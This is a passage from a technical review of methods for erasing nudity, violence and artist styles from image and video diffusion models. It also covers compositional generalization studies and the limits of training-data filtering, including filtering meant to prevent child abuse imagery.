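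One prototype was therefore too few for sexual content, at least with this method. This doesn't show that sexual content is more varied than a named concept, because the researchers didn't repeat the test on a painter or a character. Van Gogh painted portraits, orchards and night skies, and 16 prototypes might remove his style better than one does. When Cai and colleagues erased Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso together, pictures in those styles changed less than with four of the five other methods. Pictures in other styles changed less than with any of the five, so the guidance may have been weak. The prototype test didn't cover violence either.

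More prototypes might also help simply because they trigger the guidance more often. The sampler intervenes only when a prompt is similar enough to some prototype, and the best match among 16 will usually be closer than the match to a single one. To separate this effect from better coverage, the researchers would have to vary the number of prototypes while holding constant the share of prompts that trigger guidance.

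### Listing the forms in words

A developer can also try to cover a broad concept with a list of words. For the seven I2P categories, Gong and colleagues used eleven targets: hate, harassment, violence, suffering, humiliation, harm, suicide, sexual, nudity, bodily fluids and blood. RECE cut the rate for violence from 40.1 to 14.2 percent. That was the highest remaining rate of any category, although sexual and shocking content had both started higher. The list includes some consequences of violence, such as blood and suffering, but not fights, riots or weapons.

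In *TRCE*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a longer list, with 20 synonyms for "sexual" supplied by a language model. They inserted each synonym into 15 prompt templates that place the concept in different settings, then paired the resulting 300 prompts with safe counterparts, such as a person wearing clothes. The edit has the same closed form as UCE's, but it changes the model's response to the end-of-text marker, which carries information about the whole prompt. On I2P's 931 sexual prompts, this reduced the share of images with nudity from 34.7 to 5.1 percent, compared with 22.8 percent when they edited the response to the keyword itself.

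The supplement to *TRCE* reports tests with different numbers of synonyms or templates. The table shows the percentage of images that still contained nudity after the method's first stage.

| Number used | Varying synonyms | Varying templates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 19.8 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 7.3 |
| 15 | not tested | 5.1 |
| 20 | 5.1 | not tested |
| 30 | not tested | 5.5 |
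| 50 | 5.8 | not tested |

Placing the same words in more settings helped at least as much as adding words. This result is better evidence that variety matters than the prototype counts are, because the researchers adjusted for the number of prompts, so a longer list didn't automatically make the edit stronger. But the result covers only sexual content, and the benefit stopped at about 20 synonyms and 15 templates.

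The researchers used 40 synonyms for all seven categories, about six per category. The first stage still cut violence from 40.1 to 5.2 percent, slightly below the 5.8 percent that Cai and colleagues achieved with prototypes taken from images. A short list of words can evidently suppress many forms of violence if the edit generalizes beyond those words.

TRCE's second stage changes how the picture develops by fine-tuning self-attention and the query matrices of cross-attention, none of which take in text directly. It does this for the first half of the denoising steps, when the outlines form. Training moves the noise prediction toward the prediction for the safe counterpart and away from that for the unwanted concept. With both stages, nudity fell to 1.3 percent on the sexual prompts. In the test on all seven categories, violence fell to 3.0 percent and the overall rate to 2.0 percent. Cai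 and colleagues got 5.7 percent overall when they tested TRCE themselves. If the original figures are right, TRCE did better than the prototypes in every category.

TRCE's results also don't fit the idea that named concepts are always easier to erase. After TRCE erased Van Gogh's style, the language model GPT-4o still recognized it in 20 percent of images, down from 95 percent. About a fifth of the original rate remained, compared with only 4 percent for nudity. The comparison is rough because the style test used 20 prompts per artist and a different judge. For SD-XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the supplement gives example pictures but no rates.

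### Erasing a word's neighbors

Some concepts have a natural list of narrower ones. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) groups macaws and bald eagles under "bird" and erases them with one shared set of trained parameters. A developer could take a list of birds from a field guide, but there is no agreed list of the kinds of violence.

GrOCE, which Han, Sun and colleagues (2025) first described in a preprint, builds such a list automatically. It links words in the text encoder's vocabulary that have similar vectors. Starting from the target word, it collects up to eight close neighbors, then subtracts their directions from the prompt's vectors without changing the model's weights.

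If the target is "violence" and the prompt is "Two men are fighting", the method can work only by treating "fighting" as a neighbor, since the prompt doesn't contain the word "violence". Suppressing "fighting" should remove the fight, but it leaves a prompt for two men with no description of what they are doing. A prompt for two boxers or a judo class could lose its subject in the same way.

Han and colleagues erased violence, shooting and pornography together and measured the effect on one concept they wanted to keep, Hello Kitty. Its pictures did not change at all. This was an easy test because a cartoon cat has little to do with any of the erased concepts. A boxing match would have been a harder test.

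## Can nudity be traced to a few components after all?

Several recent methods find the few components that respond when a prompt mentions nudity and suppress them, without trying to cover nudity's many forms. This removes nearly all the nudity from images generated from I2P prompts. If nudity were spread too widely for a small edit to remove, these methods should fail.

### Pruning a thousandth of the weights

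In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2025) worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each of the 16 transformer blocks in its U-Net contains a feed-forward network, two linear layers that process each cell of the image grid separately and receive no text. Their method sets some weights in the second layer to zero, without training.

To choose the weights, they ran the model on pairs of prompts, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat", with 20 different objects. For nudity, they paired photographs of unclothed people with photographs of people. The score of the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects hidden unit $j$ to output $i$, is

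$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert H_j \rVert_2$$

where $H_j$ collects the unit's activations over all prompts and grid cells. The method prunes a weight if its score is among the top $k$ percent for that output when the prompts contain the concept, and if the score is also higher with the concept than without it. Since $|W_{ij}|$ is the same in both runs, the second condition only checks whether unit $j$ responds more strongly to the concept.

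Suppose two weights both make the top $k$ percent. The first is 0.5, and its unit's activity falls from 7 to 6 when the concept appears, so its score drops from 3.5 to 3 and the method keeps the weight. The second is only 0.2, but its unit's activity rises from 5 to 20, so its score rises from 1 to 4 and the method removes the weight.

Chavhan and colleagues repeated this for the first nine or ten of 50 denoising steps and removed every weight selected at any of them. This removed between 1 and 3 percent of the weights in these layers, or about 0.12 percent of the model. The U-Net has about 860 million weights, so that is still around a million weights.

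The unedited model produced nudity for 796 of the I2P prompts and the pruned model for 47, a reduction of 94 percent. In the same comparison, ESD reduced the count by 88 percent and UCE by 86 percent. Nudity didn't need more pruning than styles did. In the paper's list of settings, $k$ is 1 percent for nudity and 2 percent for each of five artists, although in another table the setting for the 94 percent result is 2 percent.

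The style results are harder to interpret. For each artist, the researchers used 50 prompts that named a painting and its painter, and counted how often the edited model's picture matched the prompt less well than the original model's. The average was 94 percent, ranging from 84 for Van Gogh to 100 for Monet and Picasso. An edit that merely rearranged the picture would lower the match about half the time, so 94 percent is a real effect. But it doesn't measure how many pictures still looked like a Van Gogh, and a picture could also match less well because it left out the painting's subject. The two 94 percent figures come from different measures, so their agreement is a coincidence.

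Pruning other layers in the same way gives a better comparison. The table shows the percentage of nudity removed and, for two artists, the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt. Lower similarity means stronger erasure.

| Layers pruned | Nudity removed | Van Gogh | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second feed-forward layer, U-Net | 94.1 | 29.2 | 23.6 |
| First feed-forward layer, U-Net | 67.8 | 32.7 | 30.6 |
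| Value matrices of cross-attention | 46.2 | 32.7 | 30.3 |
| Second feed-forward layer, text encoder | 9.1 | 33.2 | 32.6 |

The same layers worked best for nudity and for both painters, and the text encoder worked worst for all three. By this test, nudity isn't located anywhere unusual. The researchers also applied the method to Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SD-XL, but only for styles, and didn't test violence on any model.

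### One unit in the text encoder

Pruning the text encoder removed only 9 percent of the nudity. But SNCE, the method in *A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025), removed almost all of it from Stable Diffusion 1.4 while changing only the text encoder.

The "neuron" in the title is a unit in a sparse autoencoder, a network separate from Stable Diffusion that He and colleagues trained. The autoencoder rewrites each 768-number text vector as a combination of 3,072 units, of which only 32 can be active at a time. The hope is that each unit will then stand for one recognizable idea. Each unit has its own direction in the space of text vectors, so suppressing a unit moves the vectors along that direction, which can change all 768 numbers.

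To find the unit for nudity, they had a language model write 100 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention it. A unit qualifies if it is active for prompts with the concept and never for prompts without it. The method ranks the qualifying units by

$$s_i = f_i \cdot \bar{z}_i$$

where $f_i$ is the number of token positions at which unit $i$ is active and $\bar{z}_i$ is its average activation. Before the text reaches the U-Net, the method subtracts the top unit's direction from the prompt's vectors.

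As written in the paper, the formula scales the subtraction by the unit's response to a list of words for nudity, not its response to the user's prompt. Every prompt would then get the same shift away from nudity, even if it never activates the unit. This could explain why SNCE succeeds in the text encoder where pruning fails. Pruning weakens the encoder's reaction to particular words, so it does little when a prompt implies nudity without using them, while a constant shift affects those prompts too. It would also make SNCE more like a negative prompt than the removal of a component.

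On I2P, suppressing one unit reduced NudeNet's detections from 646 to 25. Suppressing ten units left 23 detections, and suppressing 20 left 17, so the first unit accounted for nearly all of the reduction. When detections of feet, bellies and armpits are excluded, suppressing one unit reduced the count from 304 to 7. Images generated from ordinary captions matched their text slightly less well, with a CLIP score of 30.97 instead of 31.34.

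These results count against the claim that broad concepts need many directions. Cai and colleagues found one prototype too few for sexual content, but here one direction was enough to remove 96 percent of the detections. However, the autoencoder's 30,000 training texts included I2P, the benchmark He and colleagues then used for testing. This is a milder problem than training a classifier on its test set, because the autoencoder only learned to reconstruct the prompts, without labels. Its units may still work better on I2P than on new prompts.

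Autoencoders also normally split a concept across many units, according to *SAEmnesia*, which uses labeled training to force each concept into one. The number of units therefore depends partly on how researchers train the autoencoder, and is weak evidence of how many components of the image generator are involved.

SNCE was much less successful with violence than with nudity. On I2P's violence prompts, it reduced the share of images that Q16 flagged from 40.1 to 17.7 percent, leaving 44 percent of the original rate. On the sexual prompts, it reduced the share with nudity from 17.8 to 1.5 percent, leaving 8 percent. ESD and RECE did better than SNCE on violence.

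A likely reason is that He and colleagues' search for a violence unit found one for blood. Their word list was "violence, blood, bleeding", and all five sample pairs in the paper concern blood, including a bleeding warrior and a still life of bloody bandages. There were separate units for guns and knives, but none for fights or riots. The paper illustrates the gun and knife units with a few pictures but gives no erasure rates for them.

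### Removing only the part that isn't shared

If a direction for nudity also encodes something harmless, subtracting it damages both. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, tried to separate the two, again in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

They scored each layer by how much attention passes between sensitive words and the nouns they describe, minus how much the sensitive wording disturbs attention elsewhere in the prompt. Layer 10 scored highest, so they trained a sparse autoencoder there and ranked its units with roughly the same score SNCE uses.

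The new step looks for harmless units that depend on the same directions. Shi and colleagues subtract the sensitive units' contribution from a text vector, pass the result through the autoencoder again, and record which other units change most. They call these coupled neurons. Let $d$ be the total contribution of the sensitive units and let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions of the coupled neurons. The edit is

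$$d^* = (I - QQ^\top)\,d, \qquad \tilde{h} = h - \lambda d^*$$

where $h$ is the text vector before the edit and $\tilde{h}$ the one after it. The matrix $QQ^\top$ picks out the part of $d$ that lies within the protected directions, and the formula removes that part before subtracting the rest.

In a simplified example, text vectors have two entries, nudity lies along $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the first entry also carries information about human bodies. Plain suppression subtracts from both entries. OrthoEraser subtracts only a multiple of $(0, 0.8)$, leaving the first entry unchanged. The method can work only if the projection leaves something to subtract. If nudity consisted entirely of directions worth protecting, $d^*$ would be zero.

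Suppressing the selected units cut detections on I2P from 646 to 5 and barely changed the CLIP score for ordinary captions (31.33 compared with 31.34). Suppressing randomly chosen units left 598 detections, so the choice of units mattered. Amplifying the selected units raised the count to 691, only 7 percent above the unedited model, which is a modest increase for units that the paper describes as critical switches.

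The researchers also tried layer 9, which left 17 detections, and layer 3, which left 24. They conclude that the choice of layer is crucial, but even the worst of the three layers removed 96 percent of the detections. If nudity had a single location in the encoder, an edit at layer 3 should work much worse than one at layer 10.

The comparison meant to show the value of the projection also has a problem. Plain suppression gave 17 detections, a CLIP score of 30.87 and an FID of 16.64, which exactly match the figures He and colleagues published for SNCE with 20 units. SNCE works in the encoder's ninth block, and the count for layer 9 is also 17. Shi and colleagues may have copied both results from the earlier paper. If so, the two methods differ in layer and strength as well as in the projection, and the comparison can't show which difference reduced detections from 17 to 5. At equal strength,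 removing part of a direction would normally weaken an edit.

With OrthoEraser, the violence rate measured with Q16 fell from 40.1 to 15.6 percent, which is lower than ESD's and SNCE's rates but higher than RECE's 14.2 percent. OrthoEraser therefore left less than 1 percent of the original nudity detections but 39 percent of the original violence rate. False alarms can't explain the whole difference, because methods such as TRCE reached lower violence rates on the same prompts. Changing a few units can suppress most nudity on I2P, but neither autoencoder study achieved anything similar for violence.

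Neither study tested artists or celebrities, but Shi and colleagues extended the nudity test to newer models and reported 213 fewer detections in FLUX.1 Dev.

### Matching each concept to a layer

CLEAR, the method that Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, developed for text-to-video models, tests both nudity and named people. It also works in the text encoder, here a version of T5 with 24 blocks, but it learns which block to use for each concept:

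1. A language model writes pairs of prompts with and without the concept.
2. A sparse autoencoder splits the encoder's activations into features. A feature that is strongly active without the concept counts as mostly shared, and one that is silent without it counts as specific to the concept.
3. The search starts with equal preference for every block and shifts toward those where the specific features are strong relative to the shared ones. It minimizes $\log(1 + S_{\text{shared}}/S_{\text{specific}})$, where each $S$ is a total activation, together with the autoencoder's reconstruction error.
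4. Once the search settles on one block, the method subtracts the prompt's concept-specific features there whenever the model generates a video.

For Wan2.2-5B, a video model from 2025, the search selected block 2 for springer spaniels, block 6 for parachutes, and block 18 for nudity, cassette players and chain saws. Depth therefore can't simply reflect how sensitive or complex a concept is, although Xie and colleagues infer that complex, sensitive concepts need deeper blocks than ordinary objects. The paper's text doesn't give a block for celebrities, so the locations of faces and nudity can't be compared directly from it.

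CLEAR erased named people more completely than nudity. On Wan2.2-5B, it reduced the share of frames with nudity from 67.3 to 11.1 percent, while the best earlier method, T2VUnlearning, left 18.6 percent. For five political figures, the average face-similarity score fell from 0.50 to 0.02, which is close to no resemblance.

On a second model, CogVideoX-2B, the order reversed. Nudity fell from 56 to 15 percent of frames, so about a quarter remained. The average face score fell from 0.44 (recalculated from the five published scores) to 0.18, so about two fifths remained. A detection rate and a similarity score measure different things, but the reversal makes it hard to argue from CLEAR that people are always easier to erase than nudity.

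CLEAR's advantage for nudity came with videos that matched their prompts less well. On Wan2.2-5B, the prompt-match score fell from 0.231 to 0.175 with CLEAR, compared with 0.217 for T2VUnlearning. When Xie and colleagues used a weaker setting, the score rose to 0.194, but nudity rose to 28.4 percent, leaving CLEAR worse than T2VUnlearning on both measures. CLEAR did preserve image quality better.

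The most informative test moved the nudity edit to other blocks of the encoder:

| Block edited | Frames with nudity | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 0.231 |
| 2 to 16 (eight blocks tested) | 1.5 to 11.2% | 0.050 to 0.110 |
| 18 | 32.9% | 0.193 |
| 20 | 13.4% | 0.165 |
| 22 | 28.0% | 0.185 |

Editing any block suppressed nudity to some extent, and editing the earlier ones suppressed it best. The blocks differed more in how much of the rest of the prompt survived, since edits to the first 16 left videos that barely matched their prompts. The search found a block where the method could separate a mention of nudity from the rest of the prompt fairly well, though that block is not the only one that carries the mention.

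A simple classifier trained on the activations supports this reading. Its error in detecting whether a prompt mentioned nudity was 4.5 percent in the first block and 0.5 percent in block 18. The information was present throughout the encoder and became easier to isolate in deeper blocks.

Block 18 has 32.9 percent in this table but 11.1 percent in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the autoencoder adapts to the chosen block during the search, so a fixed-block test might use a less suitable autoencoder. Because two tests of the same block differ this much, the exact ranking of blocks 18, 20 and 22 means little.

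CLEAR also reduced nudity in FLUX.1-dev from 74 to 18 percent, so the approach isn't limited to video or to older image generators.

### A route or the ability itself?

Basu and colleagues' edit to Van Gogh's name left the U-Net, the network that draws the picture, able to paint in his style. Similarly, an edit can stop a prompt from producing nudity without removing anything the U-Net has learned about naked bodies.

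SNCE, OrthoEraser and CLEAR all change the text vectors during generation and leave the denoising network unchanged. Their success shows that a small change to the text vectors can prevent nudity, which is useful to a company that controls the whole system. It can't show that the ability to draw nudity sits in one unit or block. The same limit applies to Zarei and colleagues' tests on safety prompts.

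The experiments also removed nudity by editing many different locations: the U-Net's feed-forward layers; layer 3, 9 or 10 of one text encoder; and almost any block of another. These findings conflict if each location is supposed to be the place where the model stores nudity, but they are compatible if each is a step between the prompt and the image.

ConceptPrune is a more serious candidate, because it deletes weights from the denoising network, in layers that receive no text directly. But it selects those weights by their response to a word for nakedness during the early steps. They could hold knowledge of what nude bodies look like, or they could pass on the instruction to draw one. Four tests would help to distinguish the two:

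- **Implicit prompts.** The edit should still work when the prompt doesn't name the concept. Otherwise it has probably blocked only certain words.
- **Image inputs.** It should hold when the model receives a picture as well as text, since the text then has less influence on the result.
- **Light retraining.** The concept should stay away after a little further training on unrelated material. A model that has lost only the route might recover quickly, while one that has lost the ability would need to learn it again.
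- **Ordinary human figures.** The model should still draw clothed people, bare arms and swimmers normally. An edit that ruins all bodies also removes nudity, but it hasn't located nudity in particular.

The table shows what each study reported for its nudity edit.

| Method | Implicit prompts | Image inputs | Light retraining | Ordinary human figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | I2P, 94% less nudity | Not tested | Not tested | No separate measure |
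| SNCE | I2P, 96% fewer detections | Not tested | Not tested | General captions and examples |
| OrthoEraser | I2P, 99% fewer detections | Not tested | Not tested | General captions and examples |
| CLEAR | Separate prompt set, 63% less nudity | Not tested | Not tested | No separate measure |

I2P is a useful but undemanding first test. UCE, which only changes how the U-Net responds to text vectors, also removed 86 percent of the nudity in Chavhan and colleagues' comparison. A model can therefore score well on I2P without losing any of its ability to draw nudity.

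CLEAR's result depends heavily on the prompts. Xie and colleagues also tested the edit on a second set of prompts, which they describe as evoking nudity without naming it. On Wan2.2-5B, the edit reduced nudity on these prompts from 69.6 to 25.6 percent of frames. That left 37 percent of the original rate, compared with 16 percent on the main prompts. On CogVideoX-2B, it left 70 percent, compared with 26 percent on the main prompts. An edit to the model's ability to generate nudity shouldn't lose this much of its effect when the wording changes.

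None of the four studies ran the next two tests, but other work suggests that erasure may fail them. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* cites earlier studies in which erased concepts returned through image inputs or after fine-tuning on unrelated data. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) found that neurons silenced by an edit could become active again.

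In Chavhan and colleagues' stress tests after pruning, nudity returned in 65 percent of cases and Van Gogh's style in 2 percent, or 24 percent by a looser measure. The two concepts had looked equally easy to prune on ordinary prompts, so the stress tests suggest that more of the ability to produce nudity remained. However, different judges scored the two concepts, and the comparison includes only one named concept.

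The evidence on whether these edits damage ordinary human figures is mostly indirect. SNCE and OrthoEraser barely changed CLIP scores on everyday captions, but those scores average over kitchens, trains and animals as well as people, so a model could draw shoulders badly and still score well. Chavhan and colleagues give image-quality scores for their style edits but not for their nudity edit.

Another of their experiments shows why a model's ability to draw people should be tested separately. They pruned weights that responded more to words for men than to words for women, or the reverse, and asked for pictures of 35 professions. The person's apparent gender changed in 87 percent of cases, but some of the failures were pictures with no person in them. Comparing men with women should have excluded the weights needed to draw any person, but evidently some were pruned.

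## Can a model produce what was removed from its training data?

Every edit described so far started with a model trained on nudity, so any nudity that survived may just be what the edit failed to remove. Training a new model without any examples of nudity is a cleaner test. If that model still produces nudity, it must have assembled it from other things it learned.

Compositional generalization is a model's ability to produce a combination of concepts that is absent from its training data, such as an astronaut on horseback. If a model can do this for nudity or violence, removing every example would not stop it from producing such images, because it would still learn the parts from the remaining pictures.

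### Adding two concepts together

The arithmetic of diffusion models makes some composition easy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, start from the probability of an image $x$ that fits several descriptions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ at once:

$$p(x \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \propto p(x) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x \mid c_i)}{p(x)}$$

Each fraction measures how much likelier the image becomes once the description is given. Multiplying the fractions assumes that, for a given image, whether it fits one description doesn't depend on whether it fits another. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the gradients again correspond to noise predictions, as they did for ESD:

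$$\hat{\epsilon}(x_t) = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \big[\epsilon(x_t, c_i) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

With one description, this formula is classifier-free guidance. With two, the network runs once for each description and once for the empty prompt. The sampler then adds the difference between each description's prediction and the empty-prompt prediction, scaled by a weight $w_i$ that sets how strongly that description counts. The formula does not require the two things to have appeared together in the training data.

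Liu and colleagues combined several descriptions during sampling in GLIDE, an early text-to-image model from OpenAI, without further training. Given one long sentence about a pink sky, a sailboat and bungalows over the water, GLIDE left out the bungalows. When the sampler combined three short descriptions instead, the sky, sailboat and bungalows all appeared.

They measured the effect on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with one to five simple objects. During training, each picture was labeled with the position of only one object. At test time, the model had to put objects at one, two or three requested positions. A second experiment used relations, such as a red cube to the left of a blue cylinder, and again trained on one relation per picture. The table compares the percentage of correct pictures with the percentage expected if each request succeeded independently, at the same rate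 as a single request.

| Task | One request | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, measured | 86 | 59 | 31 |
| Positions, expected | 86 | 75 | 65 |
| Relations, measured | 60 | 22 | 3 |
| Relations, expected | 60 | 36 | 22 |

Combining requests evidently adds difficulty of its own, and adds much more for relations. That could matter for violence, which usually involves a relation between figures. But these were small models trained on toy scenes. Each training picture also contained several objects, so the models had already seen crowded scenes and only the combined request was new.

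OpenAI had trained the public version of GLIDE to avoid generating people, and compositions that included a person failed because addition can't supply a part the model lacks. In another failure, the prompt asked for a bear in a red forest, and the model had both parts but made the bear red.

### Withholding combinations of shape, color and size

Nobody can list everything in the training data of a large image generator, so it is hard to prove that a given combination was missing. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, avoided this problem by training small diffusion models on pictures they had drawn themselves. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The model received three numbers for the shape, size and color instead of a text prompt.

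Size, color and shape, with two values each, give eight combinations. The model trained on four: large red circles, large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. Okawa and colleagues define the distance between two combinations as the number of properties in which they differ. Three of the withheld combinations are at distance one from the nearest training combination, and the fourth, the small blue triangle, is at distance two.

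The model learned to draw all four. It got rough shapes and sizes right by the fourth pass through the data but drew nearly everything in red, the more common color. Around the 20th pass it began to produce the right color for combinations one step away, and around the 40th it suddenly began to draw small blue triangles, which it had never seen.

The paper explains the sudden appearance with a simple calculation. Suppose a composition needs $n$ separate abilities, and the model has a chance $p$ of acquiring each one in any time step. The chance that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

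$$P(n) = \big(1 - (1-p)^t\big)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, the chance of having a given ability is 64 percent after 20 steps, but the chance of having all three is only 26 percent. After 60 steps, the figures are 95 and 87 percent, so the gap narrows quickly. In the experiment, color delayed the combination because the model learned it well after shape and size.

Okawa and colleagues also varied how many examples of a given kind the training data contained. The model learned to change an object's color from about ten pictures of large blue circles. It needed more examples to learn to change the shape, and below a certain number it didn't learn to do so. They point out that no filter for a large dataset can be perfect, but suggest that an imperfect filter may be enough if it keeps the number of harmful examples below such a threshold.

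That is encouraging only for concepts a model can't build from others. The model learned blue only from large blue circles, so removing most of them removed most of its examples of the color. But it could draw a small blue triangle without having seen one in training. Removing every example of a composed concept may therefore not stop a model from producing it.

A model's ability to combine concepts also depends on how they appear in the training data. In another run, the only small objects in the training data were blue triangles. When prompted for small circles, the model drew small triangles, because the data gave it no way to separate "small" from "triangle". Adding the missing combinations in a later round of training didn't fix the error.

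Real generators show the same unevenness. In the paper's examples, Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colors, but when asked for a panda in an unusual color, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead. Okawa and colleagues suspect its training data had no pandas in other colors. They also repeated the experiment on photographs of celebrities, using gender, smile and hair color as the properties. The model again tended to learn combinations further from the training data later, and it did not reach full accuracy on all of them. They caution that results from such simple models are hypotheses about large ones.

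### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal

A model trained without a concept may still be able to produce it, even if it doesn't do so on request. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, where they trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles and asked for small blue ones.

At first the models drew the closest match among the circles they had seen in training. If the two sizes differed more conspicuously than the two colors, they drew small red circles, which had the right size but the wrong color. Later in training, the output shifted abruptly toward the small blue circles requested. After about 8,000 training steps, some of five identical runs produced these almost every time, while others still failed. But all five could produce them from about step 6,000 when the researchers used methods other than ordinary prompting.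 The runs that failed had learned to vary size and color separately, but ordinary prompts didn't yet trigger that ability.

The same thing happened with photographs of faces, where the properties were gender and hats. After two million training steps, the model still didn't draw women with hats from ordinary prompts, but it could be made to do so by other means. A model's failure to produce something from ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that filtering kept it from learning how, just as it was weak evidence that editing had removed the ability.

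Incomplete captions make composition less reliable. Park and colleagues trained a model on red triangles, red circles and blue circles, and removed the word "red" from some of the triangle captions. With complete captions, the model correctly drew a blue triangle, which was not in its training data. As more triangle captions omitted the word, the triangles it drew turned purple. When all of them omitted it, the triangles were red, because the model had learned redness as part of being a triangle. Captions on the web leave out most of what a picture shows, so a large generator may fail to separate concepts that these small models separate easily with full labels.

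### Stable Diffusion 2.0

The best-known attempt to remove nudity before training is Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company trained it from scratch on part of LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned web images, after filtering out explicit pornography. The company used a classifier to estimate how likely each image was to be unsafe and set the cutoff at 0.1, so even images rated probably safe could be dropped.

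On the I2P prompts, Gandikota and colleagues found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Together, the training-data filter and the other changes between versions reduced the count by 48 percent, far less than editing version 1.4 with ESD-u did.

Several mundane explanations could account for the 417 images without the model having composed nudity from clothed people, swimwear and bare arms.

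The filter may have let nude pictures through. If, for illustration, 1 percent of five billion images were explicit and the classifier missed 1 percent of those, 500,000 explicit images would remain. Okawa and colleagues' toy model learned a color from only about ten pictures. The filter's strict cutoff should have let fewer nudes through by removing images the classifier was unsure about, but it would not have removed those the classifier rated as clearly safe.

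The filter also targeted only pornography, but NudeNet's counts can include bare bellies, which a model can learn from beach pictures. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitals as sexually explicit, and both versions would have scored lower by that rule.

Some of the 417 images did show explicit nudity, however. NudeNet often raises false alarms for male genitals, so Gandikota and colleagues checked that category by hand and found that the number had fallen by only 60 percent in Stable Diffusion 2.0. Anatomy that rarely appears outside nude pictures would also be the hardest for a model to assemble from other parts, so its survival suggests that some examples remained in the training data, whether pornographic pictures that the filter missed or paintings and medical images that it allowed.

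The comparison is also weakened by a change in text encoder. Stability AI used OpenAI's CLIP in version 1.4 and replaced it in version 2.0 with OpenCLIP, a similar network trained on LAION data. I2P consists of prompts that people had written for the older model, so some of the drop from 796 to 417 may have occurred because the new encoder processed those prompts differently.

The case of artists' names suggests that the encoder matters a great deal. Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, noted that adding the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski's name to a prompt no longer worked, though it had been a popular trick with earlier versions. Stability AI told Creative Bloq that it had not removed artists' images from the training data and had changed only how the software encoded and retrieved data. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports the explanation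 of company founder Emad Mostaque that OpenAI's data contained many celebrities and artists and LAION's did not.

A new encoder seriously weakened some named styles that nobody had filtered out, while a filter designed to remove nudity reduced it by about half. This fits the earlier evidence that control over a named style depends heavily on how the encoder represents the name. However, Stable Diffusion 2.0 is weak evidence for composition, because leftover examples and a broad detector could account for all 417 images.

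Stability AI soon relaxed the filter. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the data. For version 2.1, the company raised the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.98, which removes only images that the classifier scores as almost certainly unsafe.

A better experiment would train the same architecture twice, on filtered and unfiltered data, and change nothing else.

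### Filtering as a defense against abuse imagery

Some child-safety proposals would remove all pictures of children from training data so that image generators can't produce child sexual abuse material. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), a study led by Ana-Maria Cretu of the German research center CISPA, tested how much protection this gives. The researchers used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in, so they produced no abusive material.

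*Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) compares more than twenty automatic methods for finding pictures of children. These methods detected about 94 percent of such pictures, which still leaves a very large number in a dataset of billions. The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. Filtering made the stand-in for CSAM only slightly harder to generate, and it also changed how the models drew related subjects, such as mothers. The study concludes that current filters offer limited protection for models kept on a company's servers and none for models whose weights are public.

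This design answers the question about the encoder that Stable Diffusion 2.0 left open, because the models were meant to differ only in their training data. It doesn't isolate composition, since some pictures of children remained after filtering. Like the nudity in Stable Diffusion 2.0, the result mainly shows how much an imperfect filter leaves behind. A stand-in also can't show how often a model would produce the illegal material itself.

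Child-safety organizations nevertheless treat composition as a real risk. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, warns in its 2025 progress report *Safety by Design* that removing abuse material from training data isn't enough, because models can combine concepts they learned separately. It advises developers to keep depictions of children and adult sexual content out of the same training set, whether for images, video or audio. Stability AI commits to this separation in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*. The separation requires developers to exclude material that is lawful by itself, in addition to illegal images.

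### What perfect removal would leave behind

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a perfect filter wouldn't guarantee that a model can't do what its developer wanted to prevent. The paper divides knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, which combine them. In its example, anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops.

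If a developer removes every trace of tigers from the training data, the model can still learn the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", the last two of which are required for generating zebras. A prompt that describes a tiger in those terms can therefore still produce one. Removing "striped" as well would prevent this, but the model would then be unable to generate zebras.

The argument applies to every unlearning method, because none can remove a concept more thoroughly than leaving it out of training. If a model trained without any images of tigers can still generate one, a model edited to remove tigers presumably can too. What the first model can generate is therefore the least that erasure leaves behind, provided the erasure preserves all the parts that make up the concept.

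Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removing examples from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model won't produce similar content, because a useful model generalizes beyond its examples.

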